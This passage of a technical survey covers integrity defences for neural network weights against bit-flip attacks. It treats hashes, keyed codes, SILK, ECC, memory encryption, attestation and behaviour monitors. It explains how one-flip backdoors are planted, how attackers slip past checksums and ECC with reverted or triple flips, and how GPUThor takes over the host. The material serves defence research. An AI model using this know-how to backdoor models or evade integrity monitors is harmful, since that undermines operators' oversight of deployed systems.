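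This score is similar to those used for pruning, and it doesn't describe a bit flip very well. Flipping the sign bit of a weight stored as 5 gives −123, not −5. The score is also low for small weights, which Li and colleagues found the attack tends to target. Its ranking of whole layers still agreed reasonably well with the attacks on ResNet-20, where the two highest-scoring layers were also the ones hit most often.

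For each chosen layer, HASHTAG computes an 8-bit Pearson hash. It uses a table *T* that contains the numbers 0 to 255 in random order, and processes the weights *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on one byte at a time:

*h*ᵢ = *T*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ⊕ *x*ᵢ).

The symbol ⊕ means XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. In a small example with numbers from 0 to 3, the table turns 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 2, 0, 3 and 1, and the hash starts at 0. The data 1, 3, 2 then gives hash values of 0, 1 and finally 1. Changing the first number from 1 to 2 gives 3, 2 and finally 2, so the final hash changes from 1 to 2.

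Changing one byte always changes the hash, because the table maps different inputs to different outputs and the difference survives every later step. If a second byte also changes, exactly one of its possible values restores the original hash. That is one value in four in the small version and one in 256, or about 0.4%, in HASHTAG.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar use this to calculate that if an attacker changes more than one weight in each of *l* checked layers, the chance that all the hashes still match is (1/256)^*l*. The lower bound on detection is therefore 1 − (1/256)^*l*, although they print it as (1/256)^*l*. With two such layers, about one attack in 65,000 would escape detection.

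The bound assumes that the attacker doesn't know the secret order in which HASHTAG feeds the weights into the hash, since someone who knew both the table and the order could work out a value that restores the original hash. It also assumes that the altered weights are in the checked layers, because HASHTAG cannot detect an attack that changes only other layers. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume an attacker who knows which layers are checked, but they tested ordinary progressive bit search, which isn't designed to avoid them.

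They attacked each of six 8-bit networks 50 times. The next table gives the smallest number of layers that had to be checked to detect every attack, and the times measured on a Jetson TX2, a small computer for embedded devices.

| Network | Layers checked | Time for the check | Time for one inference on the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 1 of 11 | 0.1 ms | 110.7 ms |
| ResNet-20 | 2 of 20 | 0.1 ms | 59.4 ms |
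| AlexNet | 1 of 8 | 1.3 ms | 240.7 ms |
| ResNet-18 | 2 of 21 | 0.7 ms | 198.5 ms |
| ResNet-34 | 3 of 37 | 1.8 ms | 229.7 ms |
| MobileNetV2 | 5 of 53 | 0.1 ms | 182.2 ms |

The 100% detection rate is partly a result of tuning, because the researchers seem to have chosen the number of layers using the same attacks on which they measured the rate. With three layers instead of five, the rate for MobileNetV2 was 96.2%. Even detecting all of 50 new attacks would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 6%.

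HASHTAG also reports that its check is 175 to 183 times faster than RADAR's, relative to inference time. The comparison favors HASHTAG because it covered only seven or eight layers, while RADAR covered all of them. It also divides HASHTAG's time by CPU inference time, which was 20.9 seconds for ResNet-18, about a hundred times as long as on the GPU. Even relative to GPU inference, HASHTAG's check adds less than 1% to the running time.

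The obstacle to checking every layer with HASHTAG is time, because the hash has to process the bytes in order. Storage is small, at 257 bytes per layer, or about 5.4 KB for all 21 layers of ResNet-18. An operator worried about one-flip backdoors could at least add the last layer to those checked, since OneFlip makes its change there.

### A code that ignores harmless flips

Liu, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Concurrent Weight Encoding-based Detection for Bit-Flip Attack on Neural Network Accelerators*, wanted a detector that reacts to attacks but not to random errors that do little harm. *A Survey of Bit-Flip Attacks on Deep Neural Network* (2023) describes their method, which uses gradients to identify the sensitive bits and trains a small neural network to turn them into a short code. While the model runs, the device recomputes the code and counts the positions where it differs from the original.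 Many differences suggest an attack, and a few suggest a random error.

According to the figures Javaheripi and Koushanfar quote, this method detected 96% of attacks on ResNet-20 with 12% false alarms, and all attacks on ResNet-34 with 4% false alarms. HASHTAG had no false alarms, but the two methods' false alarm rates probably measure different things. Untouched weights always produce the same code, so this method's false alarms presumably came from models with harmless flips. HASHTAG would also raise an alarm for those models if the flips were in a checked layer.

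Ignoring harmless bit flips is useful when reloading the model takes a lot of time or computation. In most services it doesn't, and tolerating flips is risky because a backdoor made with one flip may look like a random error.

Tol and colleagues object that the method covers only the most sensitive layers, while their attack can use any layer. They estimate that extending it to all of ResNet-34 would take 834 seconds and 375 MB of storage, for a network whose 8-bit weights take 22 MB. The time estimate assumes that a single code covers all the weights, so the work grows with the square of their number. Encoding the weights in separate blocks would avoid that growth, but storage would remain a problem.

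### What a secret key adds

Protected memory is scarce, but RADAR and HASHTAG have to keep their reference values there, because an attacker who could overwrite an unkeyed checksum could replace it with one that matches the altered weights.

A message authentication code (MAC) is a check value, or tag, that only the holder of a secret key can compute. The reference tags can therefore stay in ordinary memory beside the weights, and only the key, often 128 bits long, needs protection. An attacker without the key has to guess the tag, and one guess at a 64-bit tag succeeds with a probability of about one in 18 billion billion, whichever bits the attacker changed. If each tag covers 512 bytes, the tags add 1.6% to the size of the model.

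A keyed code provides this protection only if it has enough check bits. *SANAI* (2026), for example, hides keyed error-correcting bits in the weights, but uses only 14 for each block of 16 weights.

Whether the hash needs a key depends on the attacker. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026), which proposes hash checks for a language model's cached results, argues that a fast, non-cryptographic hash is enough because bit flips change only a few bits. That is reasonable for accidents and for an attacker who can flip only a few weak cells, since flipping those cells will almost never leave a 64-bit hash unchanged. The argument is weak if the attacker can write freely to memory and replace the hash too.

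A MAC also doesn't prove that data is current. Suppose an operator replaces a flawed model with a corrected one. In a replay attack, an attacker who kept the old weights and their tags could write both back, and every tag would be valid because the key holder computed it. An attacker could similarly swap two blocks within a model, together with their tags.

*SeDA* (2025) describes the usual remedy of computing the tag from the data, its address in memory and a version number. A block in the wrong place then fails the check. So does an earlier version of a block, as long as the attacker can't change the current version number. General-purpose systems keep a version number for every block and protect these numbers with a Merkle tree whose top value stays on the chip. Reading the tree takes extra time.

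Weights need much less version tracking than data that changes during inference. *GuardNN* (2020), a design for a secure accelerator, uses one version number for all the weights and a counter on the chip that increases when the owner updates them. *MGX* (2020) generates version numbers on the chip and uses each MAC to cover a large block, which keeps the added time below 1% in its tests.

### SILK and authentication inside the weights

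Tags for small blocks take up space and memory bandwidth. Tags for large blocks use less of both, but the accelerator has to wait for a whole block to arrive before checking it. In *SILK*, Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this choice by hiding most of the check bits in the weights of quantised language models.

SILK divides 4-bit weights into units of 512. The lowest bit of each weight matters least, so each unit has 512 bits that the software can change with little harm. The software makes these bits satisfy 36 secret conditions, each specifying whether a particular selection of them must contain an even or an odd number of ones. Many combinations satisfy all 36, and the software looks for one that does the model little harm, changing only bits among the 96 whose change would harm it least.

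Hiding a check in the data changes the data that the check is supposed to cover. SILK solves this problem by chaining the units together. The 36 conditions for a unit depend on the key, the unit's higher bits and everything in the units before it. The unit's own lowest bits are included in the next unit's calculation. Changing any bit therefore disrupts the next unit's check, if not the unit's own. An ordinary 128-bit tag follows every 32 units, or 8 KB, and covers all of them.

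After a unit of data passes its own check, the accelerator holds it in a buffer. In the fastest setting, the unit enters the computation once the next unit has also passed. Results can't leave the chip until the final tag matches. SILK locks a key after 64 failures. Within that limit, an attacker has about a one-in-a-billion chance of getting altered weights into the computation, and about a 2⁻¹²² chance of getting a result based on them off the chip.

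The chance of a successful forgery is too small to measure directly, so Qi and colleagues tested shorter checks of 4 to 8 bits, where forgeries succeed often enough to count. The results matched their formula. In simulations, the full design never produced an output from altered, moved or replayed data.

The hidden checks do little harm to the model. In the 4-bit models tested, which ranged from the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights to the version with 14 billion, the average increase in perplexity stayed below 0.4%. In TinyLlama, putting the check bits in fixed positions raised perplexity by 29.5%. Choosing the positions carefully reduced the increase to 0.45%, and adjusting later weights to compensate reduced it to 0.07%.

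SILK added 0.41% to the running time when reading all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Dual MAC-256, a comparison design with a short tag for every 256 bytes and a longer one for every 32 blocks, added 1.95%. A version of this design with 512-byte blocks added 1.19%, so part of SILK's advantage depends on which design it is compared with. A simpler design that computes first and checks a large block afterwards added 0.25%, but it lets unverified data into the computation.

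SILK's guard circuit is about 28% larger than Dual MAC-256's. Reading one 512-byte piece of the weights out of order also takes 5.3 times as long as with a separate tag for every 256 bytes, because the chain has to start from the beginning of its segment.

The main result assumes a speed typical of a small device, four bytes per clock cycle. That is 2.4 GB per second at the 600 MHz used for the circuit estimates, compared with 768 GB per second for the A6000 graphics card. A data-centre version would need many guards working in parallel, and Qi and colleagues haven't shown that the overhead would stay low. *LM-Fix*, which tests a language model with a fixed input and needs no new hardware, reports an overhead of roughly 1% to 7.7%.

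### How long a partial check takes to find a change

Without a guard circuit, software can check a small part of the weights each time the network runs. This introduces a detection delay, the time between a change and the alarm.

Suppose the program checks each block with probability *f* on every pass, independently of earlier passes. If the attacker has altered *k* blocks, one pass misses all of them with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*, so it catches at least one with probability

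1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

With *f* at 1% and one altered block, the chance of detecting the change is 1% per pass, and the average wait is 1/*f* = 100 passes. But the chance that the program has still not found the change is 37% after 100 passes, and falls below 1% only after 459.

A fixed rotation takes the same amount of work and checks every block within 100 passes. The program divides the model into 100 equal parts and checks the next part on each pass. The table assumes that each altered block is in a different part and that the attacker doesn't time the change to suit the rotation.

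| Altered blocks | Random checks, average wait | Rotation, average wait | Rotation, longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 passes | 50.5 passes | 100 passes |
| 10 | 10.5 passes | 9.2 passes | 91 passes |
| 50 | 2.5 passes | 2.0 passes | 51 passes |

Rotation helps most against an attack that changes a single block, which is the case that one-flip backdoors make important.

The delay in seconds depends on the share of the machine's time that the operator gives to checking. A complete rotation does the work of one full hash, so the longest delay is the time for a full hash divided by that share. If a full hash takes 0.8 seconds, as Gan and Ghodsi's measurements suggest for a 70 GB model, the longest delay is about 80 seconds when checking gets 1% of the time and about 13 minutes when it gets 0.1%.

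These figures assume that checking an altered block always reveals the change. With a weak checksum, repeating the check may not help. Two flips that cancel in a sum cancel on every pass, and a change that gets past HASHTAG's hash by chance, with odds of one in 256, will keep getting past it as long as the table and order stay the same. Changing the secret key or order after each rotation gives later passes a new chance to catch a change that earlier ones missed.

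### When the attacker knows the scheme

A defender should assume that the attacker has read the papers. Whatever the attacker knows, RADAR always detects a single top-bit flip, and HASHTAG always detects a single changed weight in a checked layer. For other changes, both rely on secret keys, groupings or orders.

The last column of the table assumes that the attacker knows everything except the secret keys and orders, and can't alter the checking program.

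| Scheme and model | What it checks | Reported detection | Storage | Added time | What a knowledgeable attacker can still exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | every weight | no tests | one total per group | no tests | opposite changes in one group |
| RADAR, ResNet-18 | every weight, mainly the top bit | 96% of flips | 5.6 KB | 1.83%, simulated | lower bits |
| HASHTAG, ResNet-18 | 2 of 21 layers | 50 of 50 attacks | 0.5 KB | 0.7 ms, or 0.4% of GPU inference | the other 19 layers |
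| Liu and colleagues, ResNet-20 | the most sensitive bits | 96% of attacks, 12% false alarms | 47 KB | no figure available | less sensitive weights, very few flips |
| Dual MAC-256, Qwen2.5-0.5B | every bit | no separate figure | 1.76% of the weights | 1.95%, simulated | nothing practical |
| SILK, Qwen2.5-0.5B | every bit | all tampering tested | 0.2% of the weights | 0.41%, simulated | nothing practical |

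The MAC designs are the most robust because their security depends only on the key, and the operator can replace a key that leaks. Replacing SILK's key requires embedding the checks in the weights again, which takes about twice as long as quantising the model without them. However, anyone who controls the host can read a key kept in ordinary memory.

### Changes reversed between two checks

An attacker who can write freely to memory might alter a weight, send an input with the trigger, and restore the weight before the next check reaches it. Rowhammer alone is poorly suited to this because each weak cell normally flips in only one direction.

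If one block stays altered for *d* passes, independent random checks catch it with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*d*, which is 9.6% for ten passes at *f* = 1%. A rotation catches it 10% of the time if the attacker can't see its position, but an attacker who knows the position can avoid detection. Shuffling the parts into a new secret order each round removes most of this advantage and still guarantees that a lasting change is caught. The maximum wait rises from 100 passes to 199, because a part may come first in one round and last in the next.

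A periodic check is unlikely to catch a change that lasts for a single pass. To catch one, a check has to cover the copy of the weights that the network is about to use. HASHTAG comes close by hashing layers during each inference, but the hash and the network may read a weight at slightly different times. RADAR checks the weights between the processor loading them from main memory and using them, which closes that gap for the changes its signatures can detect. SILK closes the gap for every bit by checking the weights as they arrive on the chip, but so far it exists only in simulation.

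## Error correction, memory encryption and attestation

SILK exists only in simulation, but many servers and graphics cards already check data every time they read it from memory. They use error-correcting codes (ECC), which store a few extra bits with each block of data. Engineers designed these codes for accidental errors, which rarely hit the same block twice, but an attacker who causes enough bit flips can produce several in one block.

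### How a code repairs one flip and detects two

The usual code corrects any single flipped bit in a block and detects any two. A small version protects four data bits with four check bits. The data go in places 3, 5, 6 and 7 of an eight-bit block, and the check bits go in places 1, 2, 4 and 8. The memory controller chooses the check bits so that the whole block contains an even number of ones, and so does each of these groups:

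- group A: places 1, 3, 5 and 7
- group B: places 2, 3, 6 and 7
- group C: places 4, 5, 6 and 7

For the data 1011, the stored block is 01100110. When the controller reads the block, it counts the ones again. Groups A, B and C have the values 1, 2 and 4, and after a single flip, the values of the groups with odd counts add up to the place of the flip. For example, a flip in place 5 makes A and C odd, and 1 + 4 = 5. If only the whole-block count is odd, the flip is in place 8. After two flips, the whole-block count is even but at least one group count is odd, so the controller can detect the error but can't locate it.

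| Places flipped | Odd groups | Whole block | What the controller does | Data afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A and C | odd | flips place 5 back | 1011, correct |
| 5 and 6 | A and B | even | reports an uncorrectable error | unusable |
| 3, 5 and 7 | A | odd | flips place 1 and reports a repair | 0110, wrong |

The three flips in the last row look exactly like a single flip in place 1. The controller therefore changes place 1, which was correct, and produces a valid block with the wrong data. If the four data bits are a 4-bit weight, its value has changed from −5 to 6, and the error count shows a successful repair.

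### NVIDIA's advice in 2025

In July 2025, after GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised customers to turn on ECC. The notice, quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), relied on the researchers' finding that ECC would correct every flip they had seen. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, the advice covered workstation and data-centre cards from several generations. The error correction built into some newer cards' memory chips turns on automatically.

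According to the GPUHammer website, ECC on the A6000 can reduce speed by up to 10% and takes 6.25% of the memory. That is 3 GB of the card's 48 GB, so a model that barely fits without ECC would not fit with it.

### GPUThor

In August 2026, the same University of Toronto group published a much stronger attack, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). It hammers the rows next to its target up to 6.6 times as intensively as GPUHammer did. The attacker only needs to run an ordinary program on the card. The group tested four NVIDIA Ampere workstation cards with GDDR6 memory and hammered four banks on each. The table gives the results with ECC turned off.

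| Card | Flips per gigabyte | Double flips within 16 bytes | Triple flips within 16 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |

GPUHammer had produced 16 flips per gigabyte, and GDDRHammer, the strongest earlier attack on a graphics card, produced 758.

The higher flip rate alone can explain why ECC stopped the earlier attacks but not this one. If the A5000's 23,597 flips per bank were placed at random, about 66 pairs per bank would fall within the same 16 bytes. Lin and colleagues found an average of 76.5. For the A6000, the same calculation gives about 12 per bank, and they found 13. The number of double flips therefore grows roughly with the square of the flip rate. At GDDRHammer's rate on the A6000, an attacker could expect one double flip in about 1,900 banks, more than the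 card has.

The group could test ECC only on the A6000, the one card it owned. It rented the other three from a cloud provider that didn't let customers turn ECC on, so those customers couldn't have followed NVIDIA's advice. On the A6000, hammering four banks with ECC on caused 94 uncorrectable errors, roughly one an hour, and one silent corruption. CyberInsider (2026) reports one uncorrectable error every two hours, which matches a smaller, single-bank test described by The Hacker News.

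An uncorrectable error stops every program on the card and leaves the card unusable until a reset. Lin and colleagues estimate that an attacker could use such errors to keep a cloud machine out of service 22.7% of the time. After each error, the card also replaces the affected row with one of the bank's eight spares. After 18 hours of hammering, the A6000 ran out of spares in one bank and flagged itself as defective.

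The silent corruption happened the same way as in the small example. Three bits flipped in one block, and the card treated them as a single correctable error and flipped a fourth bit while trying to repair it.

Lin and colleagues infer from the errors they saw that NVIDIA protects every 16 bytes of data with one byte of check bits, using a code that detects every double flip. Those two claims can't both be exactly right. In the small code, four check bits protect a block of eight bits, including the check bits themselves. This is the largest block for which four check bits can correct every single flip and detect every double one. Each extra check bit doubles the maximum, so eight check bits allow a block of 128 bits, of which only 120 are data, but 16 bytes contain 128 data bits. If the inferred layout is correct, some double flips must look like single ones and be silently miscorrected.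 The group reports no such case, so they may be rare, or the layout may be slightly different.

### From an ECC error to control of the card

With ECC enabled, an attacker is very unlikely to be able to change a chosen weight directly. The A6000 produced one silent error in about 512 MB of memory after days of hammering, and the attacker would need such an error to hit the right bits of the right weight.

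Lin and colleagues instead attacked the card's page tables, as GPUBreach had done. The one silent error and 26 of the 94 uncorrectable ones were in suitable positions. Even detected errors were useful, because programs already running on the card could use the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before the card stopped them. After about four days of preparation, the attack gained read and write access to restricted memory in less than two minutes, and the group used that access to take control of the host computer.

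The A6000 is the only card on which the GPUThor paper demonstrates a host takeover with ECC on, but The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) says the attack achieves this on all four cards. The article also says that a silent error in a served model would be "a wrong weight nobody will find". This is true if the operator relies on the card's error reports, but a hash of the loaded weights would reveal the error at the next check.

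### Cards and memory types without flips

The group also tried its attack on one gigabyte of memory in each of several other cards and found no flips. These included the A10, a laptop version of the RTX 3080, several cards from the newer Ada generation, the RTX 4090 with GDDR6X memory, and the A30 with HBM2 stacked memory. CyberInsider reports that, according to NVIDIA, the attack also caused no flips in the HBM2e devices tested.

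The paper reports that the attack worked on every Ampere card with GDDR6 memory that it tested. Its appendix contradicts this, because the attack failed on the A10, which is also an Ampere card with GDDR6. An operator therefore can't tell from memory type alone whether a card is vulnerable. The paper suggests that the unaffected cards may have different built-in defences, which a more sophisticated attack might overcome.

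Lin and colleagues argue that the A100 and later server cards would still be vulnerable to a takeover through triple flips, because their error-correcting codes are no stronger. But an attacker would first have to cause flips in those cards, and neither GPUThor nor GPUHammer did so. *The Next Web* also reports that the researchers found no flips in GDDR7 memory, though the list of tested cards includes none with GDDR7.

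### NVIDIA's current advice

NVIDIA issued a new notice on 21 August 2026. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing capacity among research institutions, summarises it for its members. NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but no longer as a complete defence, and a driver update alone doesn't fix the problem. NVIDIA tells operators to combine ECC with the IOMMU and to review who shares each card. It also recommends using data-centre products where security matters most, and monitoring for memory errors, unexpected resets and replaced rows.

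According to OSG, NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the path to the host. The GPUThor tests support "limit" rather than "block", because the IOMMU would have stopped the takeover that used detected errors, but the one that used the silent error worked with the IOMMU on. More fundamentally, the IOMMU doesn't protect a model's weights, because it protects the host's memory from the card and the weights are in the card's own memory. An attacker who controls the card's page tables can rewrite the weights without touching the host.

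Monitoring also has limits. Lin and colleagues found that the card's count of corrected errors largely stops increasing after a few thousand, and that the card doesn't replace a row in response to a silent error.

The most reliable measure available now is to keep untrusted users off the card, since the attack has to run there. The lasting fixes are in hardware. Memory could count how often each row is opened and refresh the neighbouring rows before their bits flip. It could also use a stronger code such as Chipkill, which can repair many more errors at once but takes more space and bandwidth. According to The Next Web, the group plans to release its attack code on 15 November 2026, so operators with affected cards have reason to act before then.

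### Why ECC accepts an ordinary write

An ordinary write passes ECC because the memory controller calculates new check bits for the new value. If an attacker with write access changes the small example from 1011 to 0110, the controller stores 11001100, which is a valid block, and every later read passes.

ECC checks whether data has changed since it was written, but not whether the write was authorized. It therefore misses tampering through any normal write, including one made with administrator rights, through a bug in the serving software or through a corrupted page table. A stronger code would not help, because the data and its check bits always match after a normal write.

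### Encryption, integrity and freshness

The main purpose of memory encryption is to keep data secret, though it is often described as protection against tampering. The processor encrypts data before writing it to the memory chips and decrypts it when reading it back, so someone who reads the chips directly sees only scrambled data.

Encryption alone makes a precise backdoor much harder to insert but makes sabotage easier. Processors commonly encrypt memory in blocks of 16 bytes, and if one encrypted bit flips, the whole block decrypts to random-looking data. An attacker can then no longer double one weight, as OneFlip does. But the block may hold eight bfloat16 weights, and each has an even chance of having its top exponent bit set, which makes its magnitude at least 2 and usually enormous. The chance that this happens to at least one of the eight is 1 − (1/2)^8, or 99.6%.

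Integrity protection adds a message authentication code (MAC) to each block, so the processor can reject a block that someone has altered. Freshness, or protection against replay attacks, requires version numbers. In a replay attack, an attacker restores old data along with its old MAC. Encryption alone doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can copy encrypted blocks and write them back later without knowing the key.

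None of these measures stops a program with write permission from changing memory. The processor encrypts the new value, computes its MAC and increases its version number, just as the memory controller recalculates the ECC bits.

### What confidential computing provides

Confidential computing addresses part of this problem by running a customer's programs in a protected virtual machine that even the host's administrator should not be able to read or change. Intel's version for processors is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Both encrypt each protected virtual machine's memory with a separate key.

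TDX and SEV-SNP protect memory integrity differently. TDX can attach a short message authentication code (MAC) to each small piece of memory. SEV-SNP has no MAC. It keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page, and the processor blocks writes by anything other than the owner. This is effective against software on the host, but it can't detect a bit that has flipped inside a memory chip.

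Neither system stores version numbers for the whole of main memory, so neither can guarantee that data is current if someone controls what the memory chips return. Intel's earlier SGX technology provided this guarantee on desktop processors by using a Merkle tree, but only for a protected area that was typically around 128 MB, far too small for a language model. Intel dropped the tree when it extended SGX to large server memories.

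NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, introduced with the H100, encrypts data travelling between the CPU and the GPU and blocks the host from the GPU's protected memory. The H100 doesn't encrypt the weights in its memory. That memory is in the same package as the GPU, so its wiring is much harder to reach than that of an ordinary memory module. The design therefore depends mainly on access control and on giving the whole GPU to one customer, which should also prevent an attack like GPUThor.

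The access rules don't help if the attacker is already inside the protected virtual machine. A bug in the serving software could let a malicious request overwrite weights there, and the hardware would allow it like any other write.

### What attestation proves

Attestation lets a remote customer check whether any of these protections are on. The hardware hashes the software it loads at start-up and keeps the results where that software can't alter them. The customer sends a random number, and the hardware signs it together with the hashes, using a private key that the manufacturer can vouch for. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old signed response.

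Attestation normally proves which software started, but not which model it loaded, because the weights are usually read from a file later. To cover the weights, the measured software has to hash them and either reject any model with the wrong hash or add the hash to the signed statement. The hardware confirms only the program's identity, so proof of which model was loaded depends on the program doing this correctly.

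Attestation also misses changes made after the program hashes the weights. If the program hashed them at nine o'clock, an attacker changed a weight at ten, and the hardware signed the statement at noon, the statement would still contain the hash from nine. The random number shows that the signature is new, but the hash can be hours old.

To detect tampering while a model is answering requests, the attested program must repeatedly hash the loaded weights and report each result. The detection delay is the same as for any repeated hash. Attestation adds evidence that the real checker produced the result, which an ordinary checker can't provide on a machine the attacker controls. The checker must still be protected from the program it checks, because a bug that exposes the weights might also expose the checker.

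### Devices attached to the memory

Two physical attacks published in 2025, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, exploit the lack of freshness. Both require someone to open the server and put a small circuit board between the processor and its memory.

Battering RAM attacked DDR4 memory with a board that redirects some of the processor's memory accesses, so the processor can receive and accept old or misplaced encrypted data. TEE.fail recorded encrypted traffic to DDR5 memory. The processors it targeted always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, and the researchers used these repetitions to recover secrets, including attestation keys. Someone with such a key can forge an attestation for a machine that has no protection.

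Intel and AMD both say these products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. That limit is reasonable for a customer worried about other customers or remote administrators, but much less reassuring for one who distrusts the people who can enter the building. Attestation doesn't show whether anyone has opened the server.

The table compares the protections by route of access. "Other software" means a program outside the protected virtual machine, whether it uses administrator rights or a corrupted page table.

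| Protection | One flip in a block | Three flips in a block | Write by other software | Write by the serving program | Device on the memory wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECC | repairs it | may miscorrect it silently | none | none | none |
| Encryption with a key for each virtual machine | scrambles the block | scrambles the block | prevents a chosen value | none | hides data but accepts old blocks |
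| Encryption with MACs | detects it | detects it | detects new data but not old blocks | none | detects new data but not old blocks |
| Encryption with MACs and version numbers | detects it | detects it | detects it | none | detects it |
| Access rules of confidential computing | none | none | blocks it while the rules are intact | none | none |
| Attestation at loading only | none | none | none after loading | none after loading | none after loading |
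| Repeated hash by an attested program | detects it at the next check | detects it at the next check | detects it at the next check | detects it if the checker is separate | detects it unless the device shows the checker correct data |

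## Monitoring the model's behaviour and its machine

A customer who uses a model through an online service can't read its weights, and often has no signed evidence of what the server loaded. If the customer asks for a hash of the weights, a dishonest provider can send the correct one whatever model it is running. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) considers a customer who suspects either that an outsider has altered the model or that the provider has quietly replaced it with a cheaper version. An accuracy test may miss either change. The paper cites a compression method that shrinks VGG-16 by a factor of 49 but lowers its accuracy by only 0.33%.

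The customer can still watch the model's answers. An operator can also watch the network's internal signals and the machine's activity, which may reveal problems that checking the weights doesn't cover.

### Test inputs that react to small changes

Ordinary test inputs don't reveal a backdoor because they lack the trigger, and the attacker chose weight changes that hardly affect the model's outputs for other inputs. A customer could send thousands of photographs and get the same labels as before.

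He and colleagues instead choose inputs whose outputs depend strongly on the weights. If *f*ⱼ(*x*; *w*) is the network's *j*-th output for input *x*, the sensitivity of that input is

*S*(*x*) = sum over all *i* and *j* of (∂*f*ⱼ(*x*; *w*)/∂*w*ᵢ)².

Each term is the square of the rate at which one output changes with one weight. These rates are gradients of the outputs, not of a loss, so they don't shrink towards zero as training converges. In the earlier one-weight model, the output is *wx* and the sensitivity is *x*². Raising the weight by 0.01 changes the output by 0.02 for an input of 2 and by 0.05 for an input of 5, so the second input is the better test.

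To make a fingerprint, the customer slightly adjusts ordinary inputs so that the model's outputs are more sensitive to changes in its weights, then records the original model's outputs for those inputs. If the deployed model later gives different outputs, someone has changed it. One input can't test every weight, because changing a weight has no effect when the neuron feeding it outputs zero. The method therefore selects a set of inputs that together activate as many neurons as possible. He and colleagues report detecting more than 99% of attacks with fewer than ten queries.

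The attacks they describe, such as retraining on poisoned data and compressing the model, usually change many weights. A single flipped bit is harder to detect, and whether a customer can detect it depends on what the service returns. In the OneFlip example, the attack raises one weight from 0.75 to 1.5. The neuron feeding that weight outputs 0.1 on ordinary images, so the target class's score rises by 0.075. If that class previously had a probability of 1%, it now has about 1.08%. A customer who receives exact probabilities could notice the difference if the server's rounding errors are smaller, but one who receives only the top label could not.

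Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, tested five fingerprinting methods on 270 altered image classifiers, including models with flipped bits, backdoors and quantised weights, using only the classifiers' output labels. Sensitive samples changed label only 5.9 percentage points more often than ordinary inputs, compared with 42.3 points for the best of the five methods. Their version of sensitive samples considers only the last layer's weights, so the result may understate the original method's performance.

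He and colleagues expected that a dishonest provider could not tell these test inputs from ordinary ones, but Hoque and colleagues found that a provider who knows the method can recognise nearly all of them. This seriously weakens the test against a provider who controls how the server answers each request. The weakness matters much less if an outsider has changed a few weights in memory, because the server will still run the test inputs through the altered model.

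### Checking each input for a trigger

*STRIP* (2019) describes a test that examines inputs and needs no access to the weights. It works because a strong trigger is effective on almost any image, including a blend of two images. In the paper's example, the network reads handwritten digits and the attacker's target is 7. The defender blends the incoming image with 1,000 random digits, one at a time. The predictions vary with the added digit if the image is clean, but remain 7 if it contains the trigger.

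Entropy measures how varied the predictions are. For one blend, it is

*H* = −(sum over all classes *c* of *p*_c × log₂ *p*_c),

where *p*_c is the probability that the network gives class *c*. If the network divides its probability equally among ten digits, the entropy is 3.32 bits. If it gives 99% to the digit 7 and divides the rest equally, the entropy is 0.11 bits. The defender averages the entropy over the blends and raises an alarm when the average is unusually low.

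The test can catch a backdoor that got into the model at any stage, but only when someone sends the trigger. It also takes a lot of computation. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019), which extends the test beyond images, runs every input alongside altered copies. With 100 copies, the network has to run 101 times for each request, which would usually be far too much computation for a large language model.

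The method also assumes that the trigger dominates everything else in the input. A model that gives a false answer to one particular question might not show this pattern, because changing the question could remove what sets off the false answer. Costales and colleagues report that the test did not flag one of their patches, which was made by masked retraining.

### Signals inside the network

An operator who controls the hardware can watch the network's activations as well as its answers. BARE-AI, the monitoring design by Rahaman and colleagues, adds counters to an AI chip to summarise each layer's activations. The counters record properties such as the share of values near zero, the average and spread, how often extreme values occur, and how far the activations have moved from a stored profile of the untampered model.

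A small classifier then decides whether the combination looks like tampering. Rahaman and colleagues trained it on examples from clean and attacked models. The monitor needs only a few kilobytes, so it fits in on-chip memory that Rowhammer doesn't affect. An attacker who can use Rowhammer to flip bits in the weights therefore can't use it to disable the monitor.

The monitor worked well when the attack had badly damaged the model. After progressive bit search reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 80% to 22%, the monitor detected the attack with 95% accuracy. Its accuracy was 96% for a vision transformer and 95% for MobileNetV2. But a short test with known answers would also reveal damage of that size. For language models, the monitor's accuracy ranged from 74% for BERT-Large to 95% for one test of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3.

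The table shows that results depend heavily on which part of a floating-point weight the attacker changes.

| Bits flipped | Detection accuracy | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 95–98% | 2–3% | 1–2% |
| Sign | 90–93% | 5% | 5–7% |
| Fraction | 70–75% | 10–15% | 15–20% |

In a separate test on ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, the reported accuracy was 91.3% for a single random bit flip, with 4.2% false alarms, and 97.4% for eight flips, with 2.9% false alarms. The 91.3% figure is hard to reconcile with the table, because 23 of a weight's 32 bits are fraction bits, so even the table's best figures imply an accuracy of about 81% for a random flip.

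The monitor also did well against attackers who knew which signals it used and tried to keep them normal, with an accuracy of at least 93.8%. However, none of the tests used a backdoor with a trigger. The monitor would probably miss a change like OneFlip's on ordinary images, because every activation before the final scores stays the same. It might still detect the unusually strong neuron when an image contains the trigger.

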